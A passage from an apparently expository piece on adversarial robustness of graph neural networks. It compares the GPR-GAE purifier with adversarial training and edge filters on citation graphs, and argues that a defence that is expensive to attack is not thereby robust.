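| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6 | 76.4 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
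| Soft Median | 77.4 | 64.1 | 60.0 | 48.2 |

GPR-GAE is ahead by 8 to 27 points under attack, without reducing clean accuracy. It also narrows the gap between architectures, because a GCN with the GPR-GAE purifier beats the adversarially trained GPRGNN. The Soft Median, which uses neither a purifier nor self-training, almost matches the adversarially trained GPRGNN under PR-BCD.

However, the attacks weren't quite the same. Lee and Park tried several losses and block sizes and chose different settings for each kind of defence. The LR-BCD attack on GPR-GAE considered 10,000 node pairs at a time, while the attack on the other models considered 250,000. Cora has 3.7 million pairs, so even if the attack redrew the whole block of 10,000 at random in each of its 400 steps, it would never consider about a third of them. The training budgets also favour the purifier in the last column, which was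 trained on graphs with 150% extra edges, while the adversarially trained models were trained on changes to only 20% of edges.

The training times are hard to compare because Lee and Park don't report them. Their adversarial training follows the schedule of Gosch and colleagues, which takes up to 63,000 passes, not counting attacks on validation nodes. GPR-GAE takes 2,000 updates of the purifier and up to 3,000 ordinary updates of the classifier, but each purifier pass requires much more arithmetic. By Lee and Park's count, scoring one edge in one direction takes about a million multiplications. A pass over Cora with its inserted edges therefore takes roughly 28 billion, about a hundred times as many as a pass of a GCN with 64 hidden units. On a graph this small, the extra arithmetic could cancel out the computation saved by having no inner search. Multiplying once per node instead of once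 per edge would avoid most of the extra arithmetic.

A clearer advantage of GPR-GAE is that the same purifier works with every classifier, whereas adversarial training must be repeated for each model. The purifier can also process a large graph in batches of edges, so a 24 GB graphics card is enough for the arXiv graph. On PubMed, Jia and colleagues measured 25 seconds and 3.5 GB of memory for purification and 200 epochs of GCN training.

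In the same paper, GPR-GAE gives almost no protection against poisoning, which it wasn't built to stop. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges before training, accuracy was 56.2% with GPR-GAE and 53.1% with a plain GCN. On Flickr, GPR-GAE did worse than the GCN. This is probably because a purifier that learns from a poisoned graph learns to treat the planted edges as genuine. Mujkanovic and colleagues' first reason for excluding adversarial training was similar.

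KCES does much better in that comparison, with 83.0% on Cora. But the attacks were not adapted to the filter, and the Jaccard filter also does well against them, reaching 84.2% on PubMed under Metattack, compared with 46.1% for a plain GCN. An adaptive attack broke Jaccard-GCN after half an hour's work, so the high figures for KCES are weak evidence of robustness. An obvious test would be an attack that inserts only edges with low KCES scores, or one that deletes edges, since the filter can't restore them.

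### Expensive to attack is not the same as robust

A gradient attack on GPR-GAE has to work backwards through all the purification steps, so it must store the purifier's internal description of every edge it considers. For the 2,110-paper version of Citeseer, these descriptions alone would take about 46 GB if the attack considered all pairs of nodes, and the inputs used to compute them would take four times as much. Lee and Park call dense PGD impractical even on this graph. On the arXiv graph, they couldn't run an adaptive attack at all and tested only graphs altered to attack an ordinary GCN. They remark that this "could be seen as an advantage".

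It would help against an attacker with limited equipment who knows only this one method. But robustness depends on which permitted graphs cause errors, and those graphs exist whether or not anyone has the resources to find them by gradient. Suppose we add a step to the five-paper model that wastes an hour before each prediction. Trying all ten flips now takes ten hours, but inserting edge 3–5 still gives paper 3 the wrong topic. A test that stopped after one hour might report a robust accuracy of 100%.

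Attackers can also avoid the compute-heavy calculation. They can replace that part of the defence with an approximation that needs less compute, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did with SVD-GCN and ProGNN, and then test the resulting graph on the real model. They can reuse a graph made to attack another defended model. They can also use an attack without gradients, such as EvA, because GPR-GAE can run forward passes in batches even on the arXiv graph.

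Defences for image classifiers had the same problem. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite a 2018 study that could break seven of nine defences because their apparent strength came from gradients that misled the attack. The only evidence for GPR-GAE on the arXiv graph comes from transferred attacks. With 25% of the edges changed, its accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 43.1% for an ordinary GCN, and an adaptive attack could well reduce or remove that gain.
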